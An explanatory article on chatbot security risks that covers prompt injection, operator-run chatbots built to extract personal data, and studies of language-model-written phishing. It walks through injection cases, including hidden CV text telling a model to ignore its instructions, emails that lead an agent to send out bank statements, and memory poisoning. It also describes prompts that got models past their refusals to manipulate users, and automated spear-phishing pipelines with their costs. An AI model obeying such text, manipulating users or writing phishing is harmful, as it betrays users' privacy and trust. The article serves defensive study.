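# Security and privacy risks of deployed chatbots: disclosure of personal data, manipulated answers, spam and phishing

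## How a deployed chatbot works and where outsiders can interfere

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a system trained on text that continues whatever text it receives. A deployed chatbot is a language model and the software around it, offered as a service to the public or to staff. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Copilot from Microsoft are general-purpose examples, and many businesses run narrower ones that answer customers' questions.

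These services pose three risks to security and privacy. People may tell a chatbot personal information that someone else then exploits. Outsiders may change what a chatbot answers or does. The language models behind chatbots can also write spam and fraudulent messages at very little cost. How each risk arises depends largely on what text reaches the model and who wrote it.

### One question, from the chat window to the answer

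When a user asks ChatGPT for good restaurants nearby, the question is a small part of the text the model reads before it answers.

That text opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the user usually cannot see. In Claude's apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it starts every conversation, supplies current facts such as the names of the company's latest products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes only a core version of these instructions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, Claude replied that further blocks of instructions, for memory, web search and other tools, follow the core prompt (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, though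 Anthropic does describe the published text as one version, used in some chats with web search turned off.

A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model writes its own standing instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, therefore separates "system" messages, which OpenAI adds, from "developer" messages, which the business writes. Both serve as system prompts. A shop's developer message might tell the model to discuss only the shop's products.

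Some chatbots also save facts or instructions, called memories, and read them again in later conversations. According to a tutorial from Anthropic, Claude writes notes in one conversation, and they are inserted at the start of the next. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of items that users had mostly asked it to keep. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also compiled memories from past chats without any request. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat does not delete a separate memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

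The restaurant question also needs current information, so the chatbot uses retrieval, which means fetching web pages, emails or files when the user asks and adding them to the model's input. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries, and may use memories to do so. In its restaurant example, if the user once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". ChatGPT sends the query to a search provider, reviews the results and may follow up with narrower queries. The software then adds the retrieved text to the conversation as another message and runs the model again on the whole conversation.

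The context is everything the model reads before it answers: the system prompt, the conversation, retrieved material and saved memories. Anthropic gives an upper limit of a million tokens for its models, where a token is a word or part of one. Earlier turns stay in the context, so a web page fetched for one question can still affect the answer to a later one. The model produces its reply from this single text, one token at a time. It can also produce a request for a tool to open a file or send an email, for example, which the surrounding software then carries out.

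| Part of the context | Who writes it | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, often together with the model's maker | Nothing |
| Conversation | The user and the model | All of it |
| Saved memories | The chatbot, from chats, files and connected apps | A list or summary in the settings |
| Retrieved pages, emails and files | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or share a file | Links or citations |

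### Why quoted text can act as a command

Outsiders can interfere through the last row of the table. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model does so, it has followed the CV as an instruction when it should only have assessed it as evidence.

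This is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. The model treats text from an outsider as an instruction, although it arrived as content. Security writers often call the CV case "indirect" prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system. In "direct" prompt injection, a user tries to override the operator, as when a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar.

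The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases, which programs query in the language SQL. An attacker types text into a field on a web page, and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C points out that a language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

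Developers do label the parts. The software inserts markers to show where the operator's message begins, where the user's begins and where the output of a tool begins, and developers train models to give these sources different weight. In the ranking that OpenAI published, the company's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default: the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026; the changes named in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not include this ranking.)

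But the labels are part of the same stream of text as everything else, and a model learns only a tendency to follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer where a passage comes from more by how it sounds than by its label. If so, a model may give a sentence on a web page the same authority as a user's request because it reads like one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that labels, delimiters and written warnings are useful but do not make a hard security boundary.

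Prompt injection is hard to prevent partly because of how models represent words. Before processing a token, a model converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers. An ordinary model converts a word the same way whether it appears in the system prompt or on a stranger's web page. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that models of this design cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something else separates instructions from data. Attacks could still seldom succeed, and the proof does not cover every possible design. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data geometrically, so that the same word is represented by different numbers in an instruction and in a document.

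Even a model that could always identify the source of a passage would face hard cases, because users often want a chatbot to act on what it finds. A programmer expects a coding assistant to follow a project's README file, and an employee may ask a chatbot to carry out the steps on the company's internal wiki. In such cases, OpenAI allows the model to treat retrieved instructions as authoritative, but wants it to check with the user when a step looks suspicious or could do serious damage. An attacker who edits the wiki can therefore place instructions in a source that the user has told the chatbot to trust, and the only remaining safeguard is the model's judgement about the particular step.

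### Who attacks whom

The operator of a chatbot can turn it against the people who use it. For example, the system prompt of a free diet-advice chatbot could tell the model to work questions about age, job, income and illnesses into friendly small talk, and the operator could then keep the replies and sell them. The operator would be collecting personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person, such as their name, age, health or income. The model is supposed to follow the operator's instructions, so this is not prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know of a developer's messages and that their goals may differ from the developer's. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still ask these questions, so protection has to come from the limits that the model's maker places on operators, from the law or from the user's own caution.

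An outsider can also attack a user through content that the chatbot reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to research apartments, where one landlord's listing contains text meant to get that apartment recommended whatever the user's stated preferences. The user ends up with a worse apartment without knowing why. In a second, more serious example, a user asks a chatbot to deal with overnight emails, and one of them leads it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The attacks differ mainly in the access they require, since the second works only if the chatbot can read private documents and send them out, not just make a recommendation.

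A chatbot's memory can make this kind of interference last. In February 2026 security researchers at Microsoft described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open the visitor's own chatbot with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the site's owner as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, in a conversation the user considers unrelated. Because the instruction arrives as part of the user's message, a rule to ignore instructions in web pages does not block it.

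Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers without giving it any instructions. One way is generative engine optimisation, which means changing web content so that AI-written answers mention or favour it. For example, a restaurant owner might fill a page with flattering claims, laid out so that a chatbot will pick them up. Some of this is ordinary marketing, but some is deceptive. Search-engine spam is an older, related practice in which people make or alter pages to get a place in search results that the content does not merit. Chatbots often find pages through search, so spam that ranks well may also enter a chatbot's context.

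Finally, a criminal can use a language model to write fraudulent messages to people who may never have used a chatbot. For example, a bookkeeper might receive an email in the name of a regular supplier that mentions a recent delivery and asks for the next payment to go to a new bank account. A language model can write this email in seconds from facts on the two companies' websites. The fraud does not exploit the same weakness as prompt injection, because the model does what its user asks. A refusal by the model, a filter on the bookkeeper's mail, or a phone call to the supplier can stop it.

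Several overlapping terms describe such messages. Spam is unsolicited messages sent in bulk, deceptive or not. Phishing is a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click a link, give up a password or send money, and spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient using facts about that person. The bookkeeper's email is spear phishing if it uses facts about the bookkeeper. Either way, it is business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier and asks by email for a payment or another business action.

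Researchers commonly measure phishing by its click rate, the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient clicked. If a sender dispatches 1,000 messages, filters stop 200 and 80 recipients click, the click rate is 10 per cent of messages delivered but 8 per cent of messages sent. A click is not yet a loss, because the victim must still type in a password or approve a payment. Click rates also exclude fraud that relies on a plain request without a link.

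### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on these risks uses several methods to answer different questions. Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots or emails can show whether the chatbot or email caused them to disclose or click more, at least for those participants under those conditions. Tests on a working system show that an attack is possible against a given product on a given date, but not that anyone outside the laboratory has tried it, and the vendor may since have changed the product. Observations of real conversations, emails and web pages show what occurs, but only when it leaves traces that researchers can recognise, and it is often hard to establish that a language model wrote a particular email. Cost calculations show when an attack would be profitable, and so who has an incentive to attempt it, given assumptions about prices and response rates.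 Findings from these methods can differ without contradicting each other. For example, an attack that succeeds in every test may still be rare if criminals earn more from older methods.

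## Experiments on people: chatbots built to ask for personal data

A chatbot like the diet adviser described above, which works questions about income and illness into small talk, is easy to build. It is harder to find out whether people would answer the questions, and answer truthfully, because an operator who did this for profit would be unlikely to publish the results. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 502 people tested twelve chatbots, nine built to ask for personal data and three ordinary ones for comparison.

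The researchers, from King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València, combined four system prompts with three language models that anyone can download: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Each name includes the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. All three refused plain instructions to ask users for personal data, but the wording of the prompts overcame these refusals.

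| Chatbot | What its system prompt told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Benign | Chat with the user, with no mention of personal data |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal data throughout the conversation |
| User-benefit | First give the user something useful, then ask for personal data |
| Reciprocal | Do the same, but also show empathy, tell short stories of other people's experiences, avoid judging and promise confidentiality |

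The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded 98 who had failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or given the same answer throughout the questionnaire, which left 40 to 45 people for each chatbot. Each person talked to one randomly assigned chatbot about any topic they liked, then answered questions about the chatbot. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

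### Why a sympathetic chatbot might get answers

The user-benefit chatbot offers people something useful in exchange for some of their privacy. The reciprocal chatbot draws on psychological research into self-disclosure, which means telling others about oneself. *Personally speaking* adopts Collins and Miller's definition of reciprocity as responding to a disclosure with one of equal intimacy. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* summarises social penetration theory, according to which relationships deepen as people disclose more, moving from peripheral facts towards their most private feelings.

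In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that reciprocity and the order of the questions also affect what people reveal to a computer. People told a computer more about themselves when it first gave some facts about itself, such as its performance, than when it only asked questions. None of these facts were intimate, so people seem to reciprocate out of habit, even when the computer has no confidences to share.

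In a three-week study by Lee and colleagues, summarised in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a chatbot that disclosed things about itself encouraged deeper disclosure from its users. But this does not always work. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* cites a case in which even deep disclosure by a chatbot failed to create intimacy.

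Whether people know they are talking to a machine may also matter. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, AI-written replies contained more self-disclosure than human-written replies, and participants felt somewhat closer to partners who disclosed more. The AI's advantage in closeness appeared only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. Participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues knew they were using a chatbot.

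The trial also cannot separate the effect of reciprocity from that of kindness. The reciprocal chatbot told stories about other people, where a human confidant would talk about themselves, and it was kind, uncritical and reassuring. A minority of participants found the stories artificial, but nobody complained about the supportive tone, which suggests that the kindness mattered more.

### What people told each chatbot

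To count disclosures, the researchers used NuExtract, a language model built to extract facts from text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal data, from names to credit card numbers, and a conversation's score was the number of items found. One researcher also coded 60 of the conversations by hand. The two sets of codes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.818, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool, scored only 0.32. NuExtract is therefore accurate enough to compare groups, but not to give exact totals. The score counts all items equally, so a hobby adds as much as a medical diagnosis.

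The scores did not follow a bell curve, so the researchers used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the conversations by score and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. Some groups did rank higher (χ² = 218.96, p = 0.001). The researchers then compared the groups in pairs using Dunn's test, correcting for multiple comparisons.

The direct and user-benefit chatbots drew the most personal data, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot drew less than either but more than the benign one, whose scores clustered around zero (p < 0.001 for each difference). The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbot to draw the most, but it may have performed similarly to the direct chatbot because the direct one often behaved like it. In 54.1 per cent of conversations, the direct chatbot met the user's request before asking for data, although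 its prompt did not tell it to.

The reciprocal chatbot asked for data about as often as the other two malicious versions, so its lower score does not seem to come from asking less. Yet the paper's abstract calls the social strategies "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks", which is easy to read as a claim about how much data people disclosed. Euronews (2025), for example, reported that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that first used empathy or emotional support. That is true compared with the benign chatbot but not with the direct one.

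The reciprocal chatbot collected a good deal of data without making people wary. Users of the direct and user-benefit chatbots felt that these asked for too much, and for things that had little to do with the conversation. They rated the privacy risk higher and more often reported giving false or incomplete answers. Users of the reciprocal chatbot trusted it about as much as others trusted the benign one, and were no more likely to report such answers. Zhan and colleagues write that reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data".

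Participants might misreport whether they had lied, so the researchers checked some of the answers against Prolific's records, which hold details such as age, gender and country. They sampled 70 people who said they had given false data and 70 who said they had not. In the first group, 41 people had given details that could be checked, and 40 of them had given false information. In the second group, 20 had given such details, and 17 of them had told the truth.

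Of the 40 confirmed fakers, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefit one, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. These counts are not rates of lying, because the check catches only people who mentioned a checkable detail, which few users of the benign chatbot had any reason to do. But the gap between the reciprocal chatbot and the direct and user-benefit ones fits what users reported. It also complicates the ranking by quantity, because NuExtract counted invented answers along with true ones. The direct chatbot got more answers, but it may not have got the most true ones.

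Llama 3 70B got users to disclose significantly more personal data than either of the smaller models did, and its users did not see it as a greater privacy risk. It held more natural conversations and gave better advice, but some of its lead over Mistral 7B probably arose because Mistral tended, after the opening turns, to stop following the instruction to ask for data.

### The "12.5 times" figure

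King's College London's press release on this trial, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), says that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The number cannot be traced to the paper, because Zhan and colleagues show the scores in a box plot and give no group averages from which to calculate the ratio. The number is also missing from their conference slides and from *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, the summary by their laboratory, HASP Lab.

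The press office may have divided the average for one malicious chatbot by the average for the benign one. Because the benign scores are close to zero, a small change in them would change that ratio a lot. If people disclosed an average of twelve things to a malicious chatbot and one to the benign chatbot, the ratio would be twelve, but if the benign average were two, it would be six. The trial supports a large difference, but not a particular multiple.

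### A chatbot compared with a web form

Companies already collect personal data with forms, so a malicious chatbot adds a new risk only if it does better than a form. Zhan and colleagues showed 50 new participants a form that invited them to give personal details in return for a more personalised chat. It listed fourteen details, such as age, religion and income, and ended with an open question. Only 12 participants (24 per cent) gave any information. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information.

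The researchers compared this with the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots running on Llama 3 70B. With the user-benefit chatbot, 39 out of 40 people (97.5 per cent) disclosed something, as did 40 out of 43 (93 per cent) with the reciprocal one. People responded to 84 per cent of the user-benefit chatbot's personal questions and 88 per cent of the reciprocal chatbot's. Their answers were also more detailed. One participant who wanted honeymoon advice described meeting their partner at 16 and their mother's opposition to the marriage, while the open question on the form produced replies like "I like country music".

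The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage over the form. The researchers chose the two chatbots that had collected the most data, and they recruited the form's users separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to a form or a chatbot. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas someone in a conversation has to ignore or refuse a question. A person could also count as disclosing data by mentioning a single hobby. Even so, these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of about 70 percentage points, and the lack of an easy way to decline is part of what makes a conversation effective at collecting personal data.

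### Paid volunteers and mild facts

The setting could have raised or lowered disclosure. Participants had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98 per cent or more, so they were used to answering strangers' questions for money. The chatbots ran on a university's computers, and trust in the researchers may have extended to the chatbots. Zhan and colleagues reply that many participants lied even about details Prolific already held, which suggests that they did not simply feel safe. But most people in a study have no pressing problem to solve, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a debt or a frightening symptom has more reason to explain their circumstances. All the groups shared the same setting, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the amounts disclosed.

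Most of the information people disclosed was not very sensitive. They shared their age, hobbies and country most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. Such details can still help identify someone or make a fraudulent email more convincing, but the trial did not test later misuse.

The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, several generations before those behind today's leading chatbots. In a preliminary test with invented user messages, the chosen models responded much like GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, when given the same prompts. Llama 3 70B's advantage suggests that a more capable model would collect more personal data if it followed the instructions. But a newer model might also be better at recognising what the operator is doing and refuse, and we cannot tell from the trial whether it would.

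### Asking for one particular kind of data

A phone number or a password may be more useful to a fraudster than a list of hobbies. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots the hidden aim of getting one kind of data from each conversation, such as financial, medical or "authenticating" data, which includes passwords and identity numbers. The 84 participants, mostly Chinese university students, asked for help with study, work and everyday life. Some chatbots used persuasive tactics from psychology. A baseline version had the same aim and instruction to be discreet, but no such tactics.

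Chatbots that used tactics obtained at least one item of the kind sought in 61.7 per cent of conversations, about three times the baseline's 20.2 per cent. The best version, which changed its tactics to suit the user, succeeded in 73.3 per cent. But the paper is inconsistent about the baseline. In its comparison of the separate tactics, the baseline is 32.7 per cent, which would make the best version a little over twice as successful.

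More worryingly, chatbots designed to seek sensitive authenticating data obtained some in 43.7 per cent of conversations, while those that encouraged disclosure without a particular target never did. One participant gave a phone number while asking for help with exam revision. Another refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it, which suggests that a firm rule set in advance can help people refuse a plausible request.

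These percentages are based on few people. There were seven versions of the chatbot, each with and without a particular target, so an even split would put about six participants in each combination. Each person held nine conversations, so one unusually open or guarded person could shift a result considerably. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but this is weak assurance given the faking that Zhan and colleagues found.

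Zhang and colleagues also found that users rated the best version no lower than the baseline for trust or satisfaction. Since the baseline sought the same data, this does not show that people trusted the chatbot as much as they would trust an honest one. Some participants said they complied because they thought the questions were necessary for good advice, and one found it hard to refuse a chatbot that seemed so enthusiastic.

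The two studies appear to disagree on model size, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small models. But the models they compared only assessed the user and planned the approach, while GPT-4o wrote every reply. If larger models collect more personal data because they converse better, as the earlier trial suggests, this design would have hidden the effect.

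### Repeated conversations and memory

Both experiments measured disclosure to chatbots that participants were using for the first time. Many people now return every day to the same chatbot, which may retain what they said before. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), examined this kind of use with 992 people, who each discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. None of the chatbots were instructed to collect data, and all were prompted to let the user lead.

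People in all three groups reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the days passed, and memory did not significantly affect these reports. The researchers also counted the pieces of personal information in the participants' messages. The count rose in every group, and faster with memory (p = 0.011). The memory group's count averaged 3.34 over the study, compared with 3.04 for the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them, but this difference was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.052).

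This is tentative evidence for a small effect. The researchers had not specified the counts among their main outcomes in advance, and they did not correct the p-value for the faster rise to account for their many other comparisons. If the effect is real, people were telling the chatbot slightly more without noticing. The evidence is stronger that disclosure grew even when the chatbot remembered nothing. The daily topics may explain part of that growth, since they moved from what makes a good relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation with someone on the last. After the five days, participants in all groups were also more likely to say that sharing intimate information with an AI is acceptable.

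The chatbot with memory had instructions not to mention its summaries, and people may react differently when a chatbot makes its memory plain. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compares a chatbot that presented itself as "familiar", remembering earlier conversations, with one that presented itself as a "stranger" that forgot them. Each asked for facts in one conversation and for feelings in another. Participants worried more about sensitivity and comfort when the familiar chatbot asked about feelings, while some who talked to the stranger found the emotional conversation more comfortable than the factual one. These findings come from participants' comments rather than counts of what they disclosed, but they suggest that people can become more careful when a chatbot's memory is obvious.

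*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries. A more humanlike chatbot seemed more human to its users but no more competent, and the effects on trust and engagement differed between countries. A third of the participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues lived in Britain, and a friendly persona that gets people there to share more may have less effect elsewhere.

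## Experiments on people: phishing emails written by language models

Much of what people told those chatbots, such as their job title or nationality, is already on the web. A fraudster can look up a lecturer's name and subject and write an email that mentions both, but this takes minutes per victim, so most fraudsters send everyone the same message. A language model can automate the searching and the writing. Researchers have sent such emails, with harmless links, to real people to test whether the emails get more clicks than generic phishing and how they compare with emails written by people.

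### A trial with 7,741 university employees

The largest trial of personalised emails took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and students with university jobs (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026).

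The researchers started from email addresses alone, as an outsider would. For each address, their software ran a web search and downloaded the first five results. One language model picked out the passages about the address's owner, a second turned them into a profile, and a third chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones. A specially trained version of the third model then wrote the email. The researchers ran everything on their own hardware, using freely available models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, because a criminal might not want to leave traces with a commercial provider. Most of the emails concerned conferences, research collaborations, seminars or university administration.

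The search found information about 4,010 of the employees, or 52 per cent. The other 3,731 could receive only generic emails, because the software had nothing to personalise. The trial compared four kinds of email:

- The models wrote personalised emails to 3,310 people.
- A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalised emails to 100 people, chosen at random from those with public information. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.
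- GPT-4o wrote a generic invitation to a survey about the university's internal communications, which went to 2,165 people.
- The researchers adapted a generic password-reset notice from the university's earlier security training and sent it to 2,166 people.

The emails were part of the university's regular phishing training, which employees could not opt out of. A week before the first emails, everyone received a message announcing the exercise, with learning material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The emails then arrived over two weeks. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the exercise, and the researchers counted the clicks without recording who clicked.

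| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper reports a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the models' personalised emails, calculated by dividing clicks by emails sent. For the other emails, it divides clicks by emails delivered. The same method would give the models' emails a rate of 10.4 per cent.

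The human writer's emails got more than twice the click rate of the models' emails, using the same kind of information and the same invented senders. Only 99 of the human writer's emails were delivered, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for their 24.2 per cent click rate runs from about 17 to 34 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is well above the models' rate. However, one skilled person wrote all of these emails, and an ordinary criminal might do worse.

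Czybik and colleagues treat the human result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but there is little reason to do so. A person could do better with more than seven minutes, and a better model might outdo that person. The trial used models from 2024 and early 2025 that were small even for their time. ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models when the researchers tried it on a few people who had consented.

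### Forty-five seconds and three cents

The human writer took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails. The software took about 50 hours to generate 4,010, or roughly 45 seconds each, on a single graphics processor. Running several processors in parallel would shorten the total time. The researchers spent $20 on web searches and estimated the computing cost at about $100, or about three cents per email in total.

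This figure excludes the labour of building the system and checking every email. The researchers removed four emails for inappropriate content, but a criminal could skip that check and accept a few strange messages. The trial did not measure what a click is worth, so it does not show whether an attack would be profitable at three cents.

Spam filters did not affect the click rates, because the university exempted the researchers' server from its filter. When the researchers tested the filter on their emails, it flagged one out of 3,949. This shows that the commercial product could not recognise fluent, plausible phishing emails from their content. It is not evidence that language models are especially good at evading filters, because human-written emails passed too. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have used the sender names, which recurred across many emails, to detect them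 once the campaign was known.

### Comparing people with the same public footprint

According to the paper's abstract, personalised phishing by language models "almost triples the click rate compared to generic phishing". Elsewhere the paper gives the ratio as 2.74, which matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including human-written ones, divided by the rate for all generic emails. Without the human-written emails, the ratio is 2.6.

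A bigger problem with the comparison is that everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while 85 per cent of the generic emails that arrived went to people about whom the search had found nothing. These groups probably differ in how they use email. Delivery failed for 17 per cent of the addresses without public information, compared with 4 per cent of the personalised emails, which suggests that more of those accounts were abandoned or little used. People who seldom open their university mailbox are unlikely to click on a link in an email sent there, however persuasive it is.

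The trial allows a fairer comparison because the researchers randomly assigned 600 of the people with public information to receive generic emails instead of personalised ones. An appendix to the paper gives this group's results separately. Of the 547 people whose email arrived, 32 (5.9 per cent) clicked. The rate was 3.6 per cent among people without public information.

Among people with public information, 10.4 per cent clicked on the models' personalised emails and 5.9 per cent on generic ones, a ratio of about 1.8 (approximate 95 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.5). Personalised emails very probably did better, but their click rate was closer to double than triple that of generic ones.

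The appendix also divides people into three groups by the length of the profile the software wrote about them. The generic column in this table combines the survey invitation and the password notice.

| Length of profile | Clicked on personalised emails by models | Clicked on generic emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Middle | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
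| Longest | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Each group clicked on generic emails only ten or twelve times, so the ratio for each group is rough. In the group with the longest profiles, two more clicks on generic emails would have removed the advantage of personalisation. The drop in the click rate for personalised emails, from over 12 per cent to 6.3 per cent, is based on much larger numbers and is unlikely to be due to chance.

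Surprisingly, the people with the longest profiles were the hardest to fool. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models used long profiles badly, paraphrasing and drifting off topic, whereas a short profile gave them a few concrete facts to repeat. Their measurements support this only slightly. The median email reused 17 per cent of the words in a long profile, compared with 18 per cent for the shorter profiles, a difference that hardly seems enough to halve the click rate.

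Long profiles may also have given the models more chances to get something wrong. *Engineered Persuasion*, a September 2026 survey on workplace details in phishing, points out that a message has to avoid details that expose its story as wrong or unusual. The survey measured how convincing people found such messages, but did not test the Braunschweig emails.

Another possibility is that people with long profiles are often established academics, who constantly receive unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations and have learned to ignore them. That would explain why they resisted the personalised emails, most of which were such invitations, but clicked on the generic ones about as often as everyone else. The trial did not record people's jobs, so its data cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

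The two generic emails were a survey invitation and a password notice, while the personalised ones offered thousands of different academic opportunities. Some of the difference in clicks may therefore come from the topic of the email rather than the personal details. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to send some people a personalised conference invitation and others the same invitation without the personal details.

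### The trial behind "54 per cent"

The most widely repeated numbers about AI and phishing come from a much smaller trial. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or charity donation. Participants gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the study was about phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks.

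The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants received | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A real spam email about a paid research workshop, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human expert | One email by the researchers, offering a place on a research project | 54% |
| Automated | An individual email, researched and written by language models | 54% |
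| Automated with human help | The same, with a person checking and sometimes editing it | 56% |

For the automated emails, GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write a message. The researchers themselves judged 88 per cent of the profiles to be accurate and sufficiently detailed, and 4 per cent to describe the wrong person. The search was easier than the one in Braunschweig because the participants had already supplied their affiliation and field.

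The groups were very small. In the control group, 3 of 26 people clicked, compared with 13 of 24 who received the human expert's email, 14 of 26 who received the automated emails and 14 of 25 who received the emails made with human help. The difference between the control group and the others is too large to attribute to chance. The human expert's email and the automated emails both had a click rate of 54 per cent, but this does not establish that they are equally effective. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the automated emails runs from about 35 to 71 per cent, so a trial of this size could miss a substantial advantage for either.

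A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 emails from the human expert, the link covered all the remaining text instead of a few words. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link may have been easier to notice, or that the mistake may have made the email seem more human, but they also say the difference could be due to chance.

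For the human expert's email, the researchers wrote a single message for the whole group, following published advice on persuasion. It addressed recipients by name, claimed to come from a researcher at a leading university, and mentioned a deadline and limited places. Nobody researched the individual recipients, so the trial compared emails that models wrote for each recipient with one well-aimed email by people. By contrast, the human writer in the Braunschweig comparison read about each target and clearly won when both sides had the same information.

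That single email did about as well as messages built from individual profiles. Everyone in the trial was a student or worked at a university, so an offer of a research project suited nearly all of them. This suggests that choosing a subject the recipients care about can achieve much of what personalisation does. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to fail with a more varied audience, where a fraudster would have to write a new one for each kind of recipient.

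After the trial, participants explained in their own words why they had or had not clicked. About 40 per cent of those who received automated emails, with or without human help, said that the personal content had made them trust the message. The figure was about 20 per cent for the human expert's email and zero for the control email. These percentages are only indicative, because the researchers sorted the answers into categories together, without checking whether separate readers would agree. Suspicious participants most often mentioned the sender, whose address used a domain the researchers had bought for the trial.

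Emails that a person had checked and edited had almost the same click rate as fully automated ones. The researchers changed the text of 48 per cent of the emails in the human-assisted group, usually by a word or two, and corrected the background research for 8 per cent. The checks and edits took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email. The researchers also did the whole job by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes each. Full automation cost about four cents per email, close to the figure from Braunschweig even though this system used commercial models.

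### How 12 per cent came to stand for human-written phishing

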